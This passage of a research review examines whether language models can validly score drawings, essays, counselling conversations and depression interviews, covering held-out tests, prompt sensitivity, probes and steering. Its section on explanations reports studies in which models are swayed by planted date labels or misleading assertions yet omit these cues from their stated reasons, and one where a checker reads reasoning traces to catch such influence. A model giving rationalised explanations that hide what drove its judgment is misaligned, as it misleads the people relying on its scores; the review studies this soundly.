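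Researchers should also report how widely each rater's scores vary. GPT-4o scored fourth-graders' work in a South Carolina arts assessment. Its weighted kappa with a human rater was about the same for drawings (0.43) as for written answers about art (0.41), while two human raters reached 0.57 and 0.56. The model rarely gave the highest or lowest scores. This narrow range alone could produce small effects in the house experiment.

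These drawings can't show which raters understand the construct, because an artist made them all. A second experiment therefore includes 160 adults, half of whom scored high on an insecurity questionnaire and half low. The examiner randomly assigns half of each group to draw a small house and the other half a large one, and the participants decide everything else about the drawing. Every rater knows that the examiner chose the size.

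| Person and house | Cue-reader | Convention-reader, if the rules are wrong | Rater who grasps the construct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure, small house | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Insecure, large house | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Secure, small house | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Secure, large house | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The convention-reader ignores the size and relies on the school's other signs. Its scores vary from drawing to drawing, but if those signs are invalid, its average score is the same for secure and insecure people. The last column is possible only if the drawings contain some information about insecurity. If they contain none, the best response is to decline to score them.

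### Why the experts must take the same test

One objection is that human analysts might fail too, and the Chapmans' experiments make this a serious possibility. The near-perfect human scores in *CounterCount* do not rule it out, because they came from majority votes among 25 crowd workers who were counting parts. An analyst who can count a rabbit's ears may still interpret a distant house as a sign of insecurity.

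The model's result is hard to interpret without the analysts' results, which is a reason to test them too. Suppose the model shows a sign effect of 4 points. If the analysts average 0, the model's agreement with them on ordinary drawings came partly from a cue they don't use. If they also average 4, the model resembles them in this respect, and it would be unfair to call it a worse rater. If the analysts contradict each other about the distant house, the school has no settled reading of it, so the drawing can't show that any rater is wrong.

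The model and the analysts must also be tested under the same conditions. Alzahrani and colleagues found that a warning about altered pictures raised the models' accuracy from 49.5% to 53.8% but hardly affected people's, so giving the warning to only one side would distort the comparison. The analysts should get the blank sheet and the swapped drawings too, with the same case notes as the model.

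## Whether agreement carries over to new schools, sites and wordings

A model could handle altered answers and misleading drawings correctly and still fail in another hospital or with a differently worded prompt. Held-out tests check for this, each by removing something the model may have relied on. With an unfamiliar interpretive school, the model can't rely on memorised rules. At a new site, it can't use local habits, such as one university's tendency not to give marks above 75. A new task removes cues tied to one question, such as the word "helmet" in good explanations of a spacewalk. Rewording the instructions shows whether a good result depended on a lucky choice of prompt.

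Some held-out tests are easier than they look because they reuse the training questions. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes an experiment in which Liu, Lu and Qi fine-tuned two models on 3,192 essays from an English exam and reported a weighted kappa of 0.81. The test essays were new but answered the same eight questions as the training essays, so the result can't show how well the models would score essays on unfamiliar questions. The 2026 study made its own test stricter by training a model on two questions from outside that set of eight.

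### Why the model matched one school better

Qwen-VL-Plus agreed most with the interpretations of Wang Long, who follows structural rules, and less with those of the more intuitive, "imagistic" analysts. Wen and colleagues suggest that Wang Long's clear logic made his interpretations "easier for the model to learn", but they did not give the model any of his interpretations to learn from.

The gap has at least three possible explanations. Structural rules may be easier to apply. Wang Long's prose may be more uniform, which could raise cosine similarity even if the model interpreted his drawings no better. Or the model may have learned from his published work.

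Research on psychotherapy gives some support to the first explanation. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) compared three models with mental health experts at recognising ruptures (strains in the relationship between therapist and client). The models agreed with the reference labels more than the experts did, and all three reached 100% on six broad categories. The experts fell much further behind on subtypes, because they weighed the context and often found several subtypes plausible. The models matched an explicit statement to a single category. A model that works this way would probably agree more with an analyst who does the same.

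The third explanation is plausible because Wang Long published a book on the structural analysis of drawings in 2014. But Yan Hu, one of the imagistic analysts, published a handbook in 2019, and the model matched him less well than Min Baoquan, for whom Wen and colleagues cite no book. Publication alone doesn't explain why the model matched some analysts better than others, although one book may have appeared far more often than another in the training text.

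Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested whether 21 models had memorised four well-known questionnaires about personality, values and morality. When they hid the most informative word in each question, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. The models were also nearly perfect at naming the trait that each question measured (an average F1 of 0.94). This second result is weaker evidence of memorisation, since someone who had never seen the questionnaire could guess that a question about being talkative measures extraversion.

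The same method would work for drawing manuals. Researchers could hide words in sentences from Wang Long's book and in similar sentences from his private case notes, then check whether the model recovers more of the hidden words from the book. The three Qwen models that Han and colleagues tested recovered only 18 to 30% of the hidden words, but those words came from English questionnaires, and a model from the same Chinese developer may recover more from Chinese manuals.

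### A test with unpublished readings

An experiment with 100 new drawings could separate the three explanations. It would need four structural and four imagistic analysts, with two published and two unpublished analysts in each group. Every analyst would interpret every drawing, and nobody would put the interpretations online before the test. The model would interpret each drawing once for each analyst, using a prompt that includes a page describing that analyst's method, because no rater can apply a rule it has never encountered.

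Someone who doesn't know which texts came from the model then rewrites all the interpretations as short claims in standard wording. The researchers count how many of the analyst's claims the model also made and subtract the shuffled-pair baseline. The table gives invented predictions, in percentage points above that baseline.

| Analysts | If clear rules explain the gap | If published manuals do | If uniform prose does |
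|---|---|---|---|
| Structural, published | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Structural, unpublished | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Imagistic, published | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Imagistic, unpublished | 10 | 10 | 25 |

If uniform prose explains the gap, the gap should disappear when all the claims are in the same wording and return when the researchers compare the original texts. Real results would probably show a mixture.

Some of the unpublished rules should contradict the manuals. Suppose the prompt states one analyst's rule that a small house is a sign of contentment. A model that still reports insecurity is repeating a convention from its training instead of applying that rule.

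The nearest existing experiment is in *When Rubrics Change* (Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026), which used 500 essays by American students. Human raters had scored the essays on six aspects of critical thinking, each with its own written scoring rules. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on some aspects and tested it on others, with the new rules in the prompt. The model's average F1 across the five score levels was 0.35 when both the rules and the essays were new, and 0.43 when it had already trained on the same essays with their human scores for other aspects.

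That increase is a reason to change the essays as well as the rules. An essay that scores well on one aspect of critical thinking probably scores well on others, so a model that has learned the other scores can partly predict the new one without applying the new rules. GPT-5, which had no training on these essays, reached 0.45 and gave 53% of them the right score, so it could evidently use unfamiliar rules to some extent. But all six sets of rules concern good reasoning, and none rewards what another penalises, as schools of drawing interpretation sometimes do.

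### When schools contradict each other

If one school reads a chimney as a sign of family conflict and another reads it as a sign of warmth, a model that understands the person who drew it can't agree with both, because at most one is right about that person. A model that understands the conventions could match either school, but only if the prompt specifies which one to follow. Wen and colleagues used the same prompt for all six analysts, so Qwen-VL-Plus could not adapt to each analyst.

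There is a limit to how well a single set of scores can match two schools. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the two schools' scores for the same drawings, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of $r$. The scores that match both as well as possible are their average, and

$$\operatorname{corr}\!\left(\frac{E_1+E_2}{2},\,E_1\right) = \frac{(1+r)/2}{\sqrt{(1+r)/2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}.$$

If the two schools' scores are unrelated, a model's scores cannot correlate above 0.71 with both. If the schools' scores correlate at –0.5, the limit is 0.50. If a model seems to match two opposed schools more closely than this without being told to follow either, the measurement is faulty. The model's text may be so vague that it resembles everything, or the similarity measure may be detecting only that both schools discuss chimneys.

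Wen and colleagues suggest that AI could serve as an "anchor" for scoring the HTP, to reduce differences between interpreters. But the model's interpretations were closest to Wang Long's, so using it as the standard could spread something like his approach to other analysts' clients, without any evidence that his conclusions about people are more accurate.

### Marking at three universities

Moving to a new site is a milder change, because everyone is trying to measure roughly the same thing. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three English universities. They chose a prompt for each model using a fifth of the assignments and tested it on the rest. The table gives weighted kappas between the models' marks and the official ones.

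| University | Test assignments | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Average of the three models' marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Of the models tested, GPT-5.4 agreed most with staff at Cambridge and least with staff at the other two universities. Someone who had tested the models only at Cambridge would have chosen the wrong one for Manchester and expected about twice as much agreement as they would have found there. Li and colleagues had also concluded in their review that agreement is "highly context-dependent".

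Corsi and colleagues calculated that the different mixtures of marks at Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge explained only about an eighth of the difference in average error. The mixture mattered because all three models pulled marks towards about 61 out of 100, so they were most accurate on ordinary work. On average, they gave assignments with official marks below 50 nearly 12 marks too many, and first-class assignments about 12 too few. Manchester Metropolitan had more assignments at these extremes than Cambridge. But even among assignments that staff had marked in the 60s, the error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge.

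Corsi and colleagues conclude that current models lack a transferable ability to evaluate work. That may be too strong, because less consistent marking by staff would also lower agreement. Each assignment had only one official mark, so the researchers couldn't measure how consistently staff marked at each university. In an earlier study they cite, correlations between first and second markers' grades on compulsory parts of a British psychology degree ranged from 0.47 to 0.93.

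Some evidence suggests that the models used different cues from staff. The models tended to give higher marks to writing with complex sentences, but human markers did not. Measurable features of the writing, together with the university, explained 32 to 37% of the variation in each model's marks and 11% of the variation in the official marks. Random error in human marking would account for some of that gap, since no feature of the text can predict it.

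### Counselling ratings in three German collections

Hallmen and André (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*. They used 195 practice conversations from one German university. In 57 of them, medical students advised a patient worried about a tick bite, and in 53, medical students counselled a parent hesitant about vaccinating a baby. In the other 85, trainee teachers talked with parents about a child. Experts had rated the overall quality of each conversation from 1 to 5.

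Three small open models, one of them used twice with different questions, first scored the transcripts on qualities such as empathy, active listening and coherence. Many of these qualities came from the experts' rating forms, but the models were not given the experts' ratings. The researchers then used a regression to predict those ratings from the models' scores and from nonverbal measures such as smiling and tone of voice. They trained the regression on two collections and tested it on the third, then repeated this until each collection had been the test set.

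| Collection held out | Correlation when trained on the other two | Correlation when trained within the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Tick bites | 0.485 | 0.348 |
| Vaccination | 0.517 | 0.380 |
| Parents and teachers | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| Average | 0.533 | 0.420 |

These are rank correlations, which measure how closely the predicted order of the conversations matches the expert's. The system did better when it was trained on other kinds of conversation than when it was trained on the kind it was tested on. Training on other kinds usually gave it more examples, but it kept most of its advantage when the researchers made the number of examples equal. Without the nonverbal measures, the average correlation was still 0.523, so nearly all the useful information came from the transcripts.

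The choice of questions also affected agreement. One model's scores predicted the ratings at 0.32 when it judged general qualities of conversation and at 0.41 when it judged the qualities on the experts' forms. Adding the forms' detailed descriptions of each score level raised this only to 0.42. The scores apparently depended on which qualities the model was asked to judge but improved little with the official wording, which is some evidence that it wasn't just matching text to a scoring guide.

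To judge how good these correlations are, Hallmen and André compare them with the square root of the ICC, the intraclass correlation that measured agreement between Rorschach coders. The reasoning assumes that an expert's rating $X$ is the true quality $T$ plus random error. The ICC then estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from true quality, and

$$\operatorname{corr}(T,X) = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}} = \sqrt{\text{ICC}}.$$

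Even a perfect judge of quality would therefore correlate with one expert's ratings at only $\sqrt{\text{ICC}}$. For the teachers' conversations, the ICC was 0.53, so a perfect judge would reach a correlation of 0.73. The system reached 0.598, about 82% of that. For the two medical collections, a perfect judge would reach 0.88 to 0.92, and the system reached a little over half of that.

Hallmen and André call this a rough reference and give reasons for doubting it. If experts disagree because they value different things in a conversation, there is no single true quality to recover. A model that agreed perfectly with one expert would also be copying that expert's quirks. The ICCs come from small samples, and the one for teachers comes from a different question that experts answered about 24 conversations. On six vaccination conversations that several experts had rated, Krippendorff's alpha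 was 0.24, and its square root, 0.49, is below the system's correlation of 0.517. That figure is unreliable because it comes from only six conversations with similar ratings, but it shows how much the scale depends on which estimate of agreement researchers use.

The system was also much better at ordering conversations than at scoring them. Its average prediction was 3.28 for conversations that experts rated 2 and 3.94 for those they rated 5, and its weighted kappa was 0.33. The marking study looks less discouraging when judged only on ordering. Its best rank correlations were 0.68 at Cambridge, 0.48 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan, a range that overlaps with the German figures.

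The German test changed the profession and the topic, but all the conversations were simulations at one university, and the rating forms for doctors and teachers covered similar techniques. The result is good evidence that ratings of counselling technique carry over between related programmes. An interpretive school with opposite ideas about good counselling would be a much harder test.

### Rewording the instructions

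Studies usually report results from one prompt for each model, often after trying several. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts with each of three models, and no single prompt was best for all three. Giving the models the university's full marking criteria improved none of them and made Gemini 3 Flash clearly less accurate. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks depending on the prompt, while GPT-5.4's stayed between 8.8 and 9.5.

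The effect can be larger with other models. When Kucia and colleagues replaced a short prompt with the full scoring rules, GPT-OSS 120B's weighted kappa on overall essay scores rose from 0.12 to 0.30. The model and essays were the same, so a single figure for its agreement with experts would be misleading.

In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Baihan Lin (2026) ran a much larger test that used an external criterion instead of expert labels. Lin built 880 raters from 11 open models. Each rater combined a model with choices that a clinic would also have to make, such as how to word the request and whether the model should answer in digits or letters. The raters also differed in whether they scored eight symptoms separately or gave only a total, and in whether they received the whole conversation or only the participant's words.

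All 880 rated the same 189 interviews. The participants had already filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that scores depression symptoms from 0 to 24. About 30% of them scored 10 or more, which counts as a positive screen and means that the person may need further assessment. Lin settled on the main analysis before comparing any model's output with the questionnaire scores.

Many raters ranked people fairly well, with a median AUC of 0.75 and a high of 0.88. But the share of participants they flagged as depressed ranged from 0 to 100%. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost the same AUC (0.81 and 0.80), yet out of 100 people, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30 with a positive screen, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. If a clinic picked two raters at random from those with an AUC of at least 0.70, the two would disagree on 40% of participants.

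### How much of a score comes from the rater

Lin also divided the variation in the summed symptom scores according to its source.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which model did the rating | 30.0% |
| Models reacting differently to the answer format | 15.8% |
| Stable differences between participants | 10.5% |
| Models scoring particular participants differently | 8.1% |
| Everything else | 35.6% |

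The choice of model thus mattered nearly three times as much as stable differences between people. The models' scores could still reflect differences between people, because a model that adds six points to everyone's score increases the share due to model choice without changing anyone's place in the ranking. All the components that involve participants add up to 31%, and stable differences make up about a third of that. Averaging across every model, wording and format raised the reliability of the ranking to 0.85, but the reliability of the scores themselves reached only 0.55.

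The exact shares also depend on which models Lin included, some of which were very weak. When Lin left out one developer's models at a time, the choice of model mattered between 1.9 and 6.3 times as much as the person.

One test changed only the letters attached to the answers. In one format, A meant that a symptom occurred "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day", and in another the order was reversed. A rater that understood the question would give the same answer either way. Reversing the letters changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85. Even when each rater had to select a fixed number of people, the reversal changed the decision for about one participant in five, because it also changed who ranked highest. Digits worked better than letters in either order.

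Lin also checked whether the ratings were specific to depression. Only 4% of the raters gave ratings that correlated significantly more strongly with the depression questionnaire than with a questionnaire about post-traumatic stress. The two questionnaires correlated at 0.84, so even a perfect rater of depression would have had trouble showing a significant difference. More tellingly, among people below the depression threshold, the raters flagged those with more trauma symptoms more often than their depression scores predicted. The raters also flagged talkative people more often than their scores predicted. Talkativeness could be a surface cue, like essay length, but people who talk more may also mention more symptoms.

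In another check, the models received only the interviewer's side of the conversation. The median AUC was 0.59, a little above guessing. A follow-up question such as "How long have you felt that way?" can reveal something about the answer that prompted it. But most raters did much better than this with the participant's words, so the interviewer's questions can't explain most of their success.

### Correcting a rater with local cases

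Much of the disagreement came from raters being too lenient or too strict, which a clinic could correct. In one analysis, Lin used 40 participants with known questionnaire scores to adjust each rater's threshold so that the rater flagged about the right share of them. On the remaining participants, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between two raters fell from 40% to 20%.

The improvement is real, but the corrected raters were about five percentage points more accurate than a rater that called everyone healthy, which would have been right about 70% of the participants. They found 56% of the people with a positive screen. They still disagreed about one person in five, because moving a threshold can't make two raters agree on who is most depressed.

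Lin repeated the main analysis on 86 new interviews from the same laboratory, this time with a fully automatic interviewer and automatic transcripts. The choice of model explained 26.2% of the variation, and stable differences between people explained 13.0%. Good raters again disagreed on 40% of participants. Some corrections based on the first interviews carried over better than others. When each rater's earlier average error was subtracted, a typical rater flagged 23% of people, although 34% had a positive screen. Reusing the adjusted thresholds worked better, with 37% flagged.

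A clinic without questionnaire scores could still get some idea of a rater's AUC by rewording the request and comparing the scores. Raters whose scores stayed similar across wordings tended to have higher AUCs (correlation 0.71). Consistency across the eight symptoms was almost uncorrelated with AUC (0.02), probably because a model can apply the same mistaken impression to every symptom. However, choosing each model's most stable version under rewording did no better than using a sensible prompt with digits.

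All 11 models were open, and most were small. The largest had 21 billion parameters, because the licences for the interviews required Lin to process them locally. The models answered without reasoning first. Larger models ranked people better, with a correlation of 0.82 between size and AUC, but they were no better at flagging the right number of people. GPT-5.4 was steady across 27 marking prompts, which suggests that some frontier models may depend less on wording, but nobody has run Lin's test on them. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so it is unknown whether two psychiatrists would disagree about fewer than 40% of the same people.

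## What a model's explanations and internal workings can show

Changing an answer, a prompt or a hospital shows when a model's scores change, but often not why. To help find out whether a score depends on the construct or on a surface cue, researchers could use the model's verbal explanation of the score. If they have the model's weights, they could also examine and alter the computation that produces it.

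### Explanations that leave out the cause

If a teacher asks GPT-4.1 why an answer about a spacewalk got a 0, the model will probably give a sensible reason involving sound and empty space. It could give the same reason even if clumsy grammar had lowered the score, because the scoring scheme in its prompt lists the acceptable reasons. An explanation is faithful if it cites what determined the decision. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls an explanation rationalised if it persuades people but cites features that did not cause the decision.

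Readers can't tell from a model's explanation alone whether it gives the real reason for a judgment, so researchers plant a cue and measure its influence. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts and give a reason. Labels dated one text to 1950 and the other to 2025, and the researchers then swapped the labels. With creative writing, the swap changed how often the models chose the first text by 9 to 71 percentage points, depending on the model. Four of the six models never mentioned the dates in their reasons, and the other two did so in at most 5% of cases.

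With factual answers, two models mentioned the date labels about half the time, but the labels still shifted their choices by more than 30 points. A model that mentions a cue may therefore still be influenced by it. All six models are now old, and a printed date is a cruder cue than polished wording.

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) tested the newer GPT-5.4 and two open models. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. The sentence either gave fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option or simply said that the option was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, they also checked whether the model's response mentioned the added sentence.

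| Model | Added sentence | Chose the wrong option | Response did not mention the sentence | Wrong option among those silent responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Evidence | 63% | 10% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Assertion | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Evidence | 43% | 54% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Assertion | 62% | 93% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Evidence | 21% | 52% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Assertion | 49% | 87% | 61% |

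The bare assertion misled every model more often than the fabricated evidence did, and the responses mentioned it less often. GPT-5.4 had usually followed the assertion when its response did not mention it, but had nearly always resisted the evidence when its response did not mention that.

An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 points, while one attributed to the patient raised it by only 4. This matters for the HTP because a prompt may include a doctor's referral note. A model could conclude that a client is depressed because the note suggests it, then cite a small house in the drawing as the reason.

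The two open models also show their reasoning trace, the working text they write before the response. These traces mentioned the added sentence 81 to 98% of the time. When another model checked gpt-oss-120b's traces for signs of outside influence, it caught 78% of the misled decisions and wrongly flagged 5% of decisions on clean questions. When it checked responses instead, it never caught more than 32%. The 78% is probably optimistic, because Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote the checker's guidance using the same data. Companies withhold the full traces of their leading models, so a clinic often can't make this check.

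A reasoning trace that never mentions a misleading cue can still push the model towards the wrong answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such traces from the smallest model, all of which ended in the wrong answer. They cut each trace at several points, attached the first part to the same question without the misleading sentence, and let the model continue. Any remaining pull towards the wrong answer had to come from the reasoning already written. The chance of a wrong answer typically reached 50% at 35% of the way through the trace when the misleading sentence gave fabricated evidence, and at 72% when it made an assertion. The 72% figure may only reflect when the model normally settles on an answer, because the study did not include traces produced without a misleading sentence for comparison.

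Human explanations can also be unfaithful. The Chapmans' students sincerely reported seeing nonexistent links in the drawings. An explanation is useful for finding errors in a rater's stated argument, but it is weak evidence of what produced the score.

### Correct definitions and wrong applications

An examiner could instead test whether the model knows what the construct is. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to use the concepts they had defined correctly to classify, write and edit examples.

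The models failed on 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The study reports a classification failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, so the models misclassified about 28% of the examples. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly judged that its lines did not rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the false fronts of Potemkin villages. Their explanation starts from why exams work for people. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept, which sorts every possible example into valid and invalid, and let $F_h$ be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if

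$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

A person who answers every question in $S$ correctly must then understand the concept. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the poems wrong. A model's interpretation might not belong to $F_h$, so it can match $f^*$ on every question in $S$ and still be wrong elsewhere. This is a precise version of the worry that models' abilities are less even than people's.

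The researchers also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 2%. But DeepSeek-R1 misapplied concepts about as often as the other models, so a model can use a concept consistently and still use it incorrectly.

These results have two main weaknesses. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers judged from examples, without giving people the same tasks, that people who understood the concepts would not make such errors. For a model used as a rater, the classification result matters most, because scoring requires it to classify answers rather than write them. This result implies that a model's fluent definition of collaboration is poor evidence that it will recognise collaboration in a student's answer.

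### What a probe can find

Researchers can bypass the model's words and look at its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes a text. A probe is a simple classifier or formula that predicts a property of the text from these numbers. To build one for essay quality, researchers run the model on essays that people have scored and record the activations at one layer, often at the last word of the prompt, just before the model would write its score. They then fit a formula such as

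$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b,$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted score, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the weights and constant that fit best. Finally, they test the formula on other essays. If it predicts well, the activations contain information related to quality.

In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Qwen3-8B using essays on seven topics and tested them on an eighth. The probes reached an average weighted kappa of 0.65 with human scores, although nobody had trained the model itself to score essays. The figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test essays to choose which of the model's many components to probe. It also doesn't show that the probes detected essay quality. Rangel and Davalos's word counter reached 0.69 on a different collection, so a probe that detected only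 length might do as well.

Even a probe that really detects quality would not show that the model's score depends on quality. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a similar gap in models that count objects in pictures. In the final layer, a probe could accurately recover the count from the activations for the parts of the picture showing the objects, but replacing those activations with ones from another picture did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement did change the answer, although a probe could recover little about the count. A probe's success or failure therefore does not prove whether the model uses the information.

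*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed features from models' activations to test whether the models' output depended on them. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the output much more often than removing the same number that only the probe relied on.

### Changing the activations of a rater

Instead of altering the answer, researchers can keep it fixed and change the model's activations, which they call steering. Suppose an experimenter writes each spacewalk explanation in four versions, with correct or incorrect physics and in a short or long form. The directions for quality and length are the differences between average activations:

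$$\mathbf{v}_Q = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{incorrect}}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_L = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{long}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{short}}.$$

The four versions keep the direction for quality separate from the direction for length. In ordinary essays, the good ones tend to be longer, so a direction from bad essays to good ones would also partly run from short to long.

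The experimenter then gives the model a short, incorrect explanation and replaces $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$ at one layer. Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and $\alpha = 1$ makes it as large as the average natural difference. The later layers run as usual and produce a score. The table shows invented results for two raters that might agree equally well with experts on ordinary answers.

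| Change to the activations | Rater that uses the physics | Rater that uses length |
|---|---|---|
| Add the quality direction | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Add the length direction | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Adding a random direction tests whether just any disturbance would raise the score. Comparing the effect of adding the quality direction with the effect of actually correcting the physics shows how much the direction explains. If the correction raises the first rater's score by 1.6 points, adding the quality direction reproduces three quarters of that effect.

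A change to a model's internal representations must also affect only what the experimenter intends. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes measuring completeness, which is how fully a change alters its target, and selectivity, which is how little it alters other properties. A change meant to alter how the model represents an explanation's quality would fail on selectivity if it also made the model treat the explanation as longer.

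### Results for essays, judges and emotions

The closest published experiment on essay scoring compares scoring criteria, such as grammar and vocabulary, instead of quality and length. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) studied 25 open models as they scored 75 responses to a Taiwanese English test. On the longest task, probes explained an average of 77% of the variation in human scores at the best layer. Across the tasks, the last layer typically kept only about two thirds of the signal.

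To find a direction for each criterion, the researchers had another model damage good responses on that criterion alone. Two trained raters correctly identified the damaged criterion in all 104 altered responses. The researchers then added each criterion's direction while the model scored responses damaged on that criterion. This raised scores by 0.17 to 0.36 points for five of the six criteria, on scales with a maximum of 5 or 6.

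But the matching direction was hardly better than a mismatched one. If a model judged grammar separately, the grammar direction should raise an ungrammatical response's score much more than the vocabulary direction does. Across all criteria, the matching direction's average advantage was 0.0074 points, less than 2% of the effect. Overlap between the directions does not seem to explain why the advantage was so small. When the researchers removed what each pair had in common, the matching direction raised the score by 0.194 points more than a random direction did, and the mismatched direction raised it by 0.181 points more.

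Spelling and punctuation had the strongest general effect on scores, and the direction for relevant arguments had no detectable effect. The direction that best predicted human scores raised the scores the models gave by only 0.13 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on surface language than on the information about quality that probes can find in them.

This result is worrying for anyone who treats a model's trait scores as separate judgments, but the models were weak raters. They had at most about 10 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions, and their scores had a median correlation of 0.41 with human scores. The seven best models, with correlations of at least 0.6, showed the same pattern. Human raters' trait scores also tend to correlate with one another, so the models may have reproduced a human halo effect.

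Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied models that rate answers from 1 to 10 and looked for internal directions that correspond to surface cues. A note that most reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by an average of 1.56 points, while slightly lengthening an answer without changing its meaning raised it by only about 0.16. For three kinds of unfavourable cue, adding the cue's direction made the model score an answer without the cue as if it were present. Subtracting the direction when the cue was present brought the score back to near normal.

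Random directions of the same size shifted the scores by at most a tenth as much. Directions for a different cue had less than half the effect of the right one, so these directions were more specific than those for the essay criteria. But Xu and colleagues derived them only from cases where the cue had moved the score by at least two points, and made the changes as strong as they could without producing invalid or badly disordered scores. The experiment shows that such a direction can control a score, but not how much it contributes to ordinary scores. The published results also don't establish whether length was one of the three cues they steered.

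Other studies are more favourable. *Beyond Scores* (2026) traced how two models trained to judge summaries processed errors, and found an organised path from the error to the rating rather than an improvised link between surface features and scores. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a shared set of components that evaluates the text and separate components that put the result into the requested format. This might explain why Lin's depression raters gave different scores when only the answer letters changed. They may have evaluated the interview the same way but made errors converting the result into a letter.

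The best evidence that a model's internal organisation resembles a psychological construct comes from emotion labelling. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) used people's descriptions of events and their reports of what they had felt. In ten models, the researchers copied activations from one description into the processing of another. Copying them at the middle layers or later often made the model name the first description's emotion.

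They then tested appraisal theory, which holds that emotions depend on how people evaluate a situation, such as whether they think someone else was responsible. In Llama 3.2 1B, strengthening the direction for another person's responsibility made the model name anger more often, and weakening it made guilt more common. A list of emotional words would probably not produce this pattern. But the model is very small, and the researchers analysed only descriptions on which it already agreed with the writer. The paper also gives conflicting results for a harder test, in which they strengthened pleasantness and another person's responsibility together. The main text reports more pride and no joy, while a caption reports more joy, as the theory predicts.

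Steering can also have little effect when a probe works well. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, found directions for empathy in three models that write supportive replies. Adding the direction for sharing someone's feelings raised an automatic empathy score in all three. The increase was 26% of the gap between scores for replies to emotional and neutral prompts in Qwen, but only 8% in Llama and 4% in Gemma.

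### Grading mechanisms as signs of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose a way to interpret such findings. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts connect, and they distinguish three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of internal mechanism.

On one account, a model has conceptual understanding when a single internal feature unites many different appearances of the same thing. The main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in descriptions, pictures and several languages. Only that bridge triggers its strongest responses, which suggests that it represents this particular bridge rather than bridges or landmarks in general. The feature also affects what the model writes. When researchers set its activation to ten times the normal maximum,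 the model wrote that it was the bridge.

The next level, state-of-the-world understanding, requires the model to connect such features into facts and keep track of changes. At the highest level, principled understanding, the model replaces memorised facts with a compact rule. Beckmann and Queloz point to networks that memorise their training examples for a long time and then suddenly begin to solve new ones, usually while becoming simpler inside.

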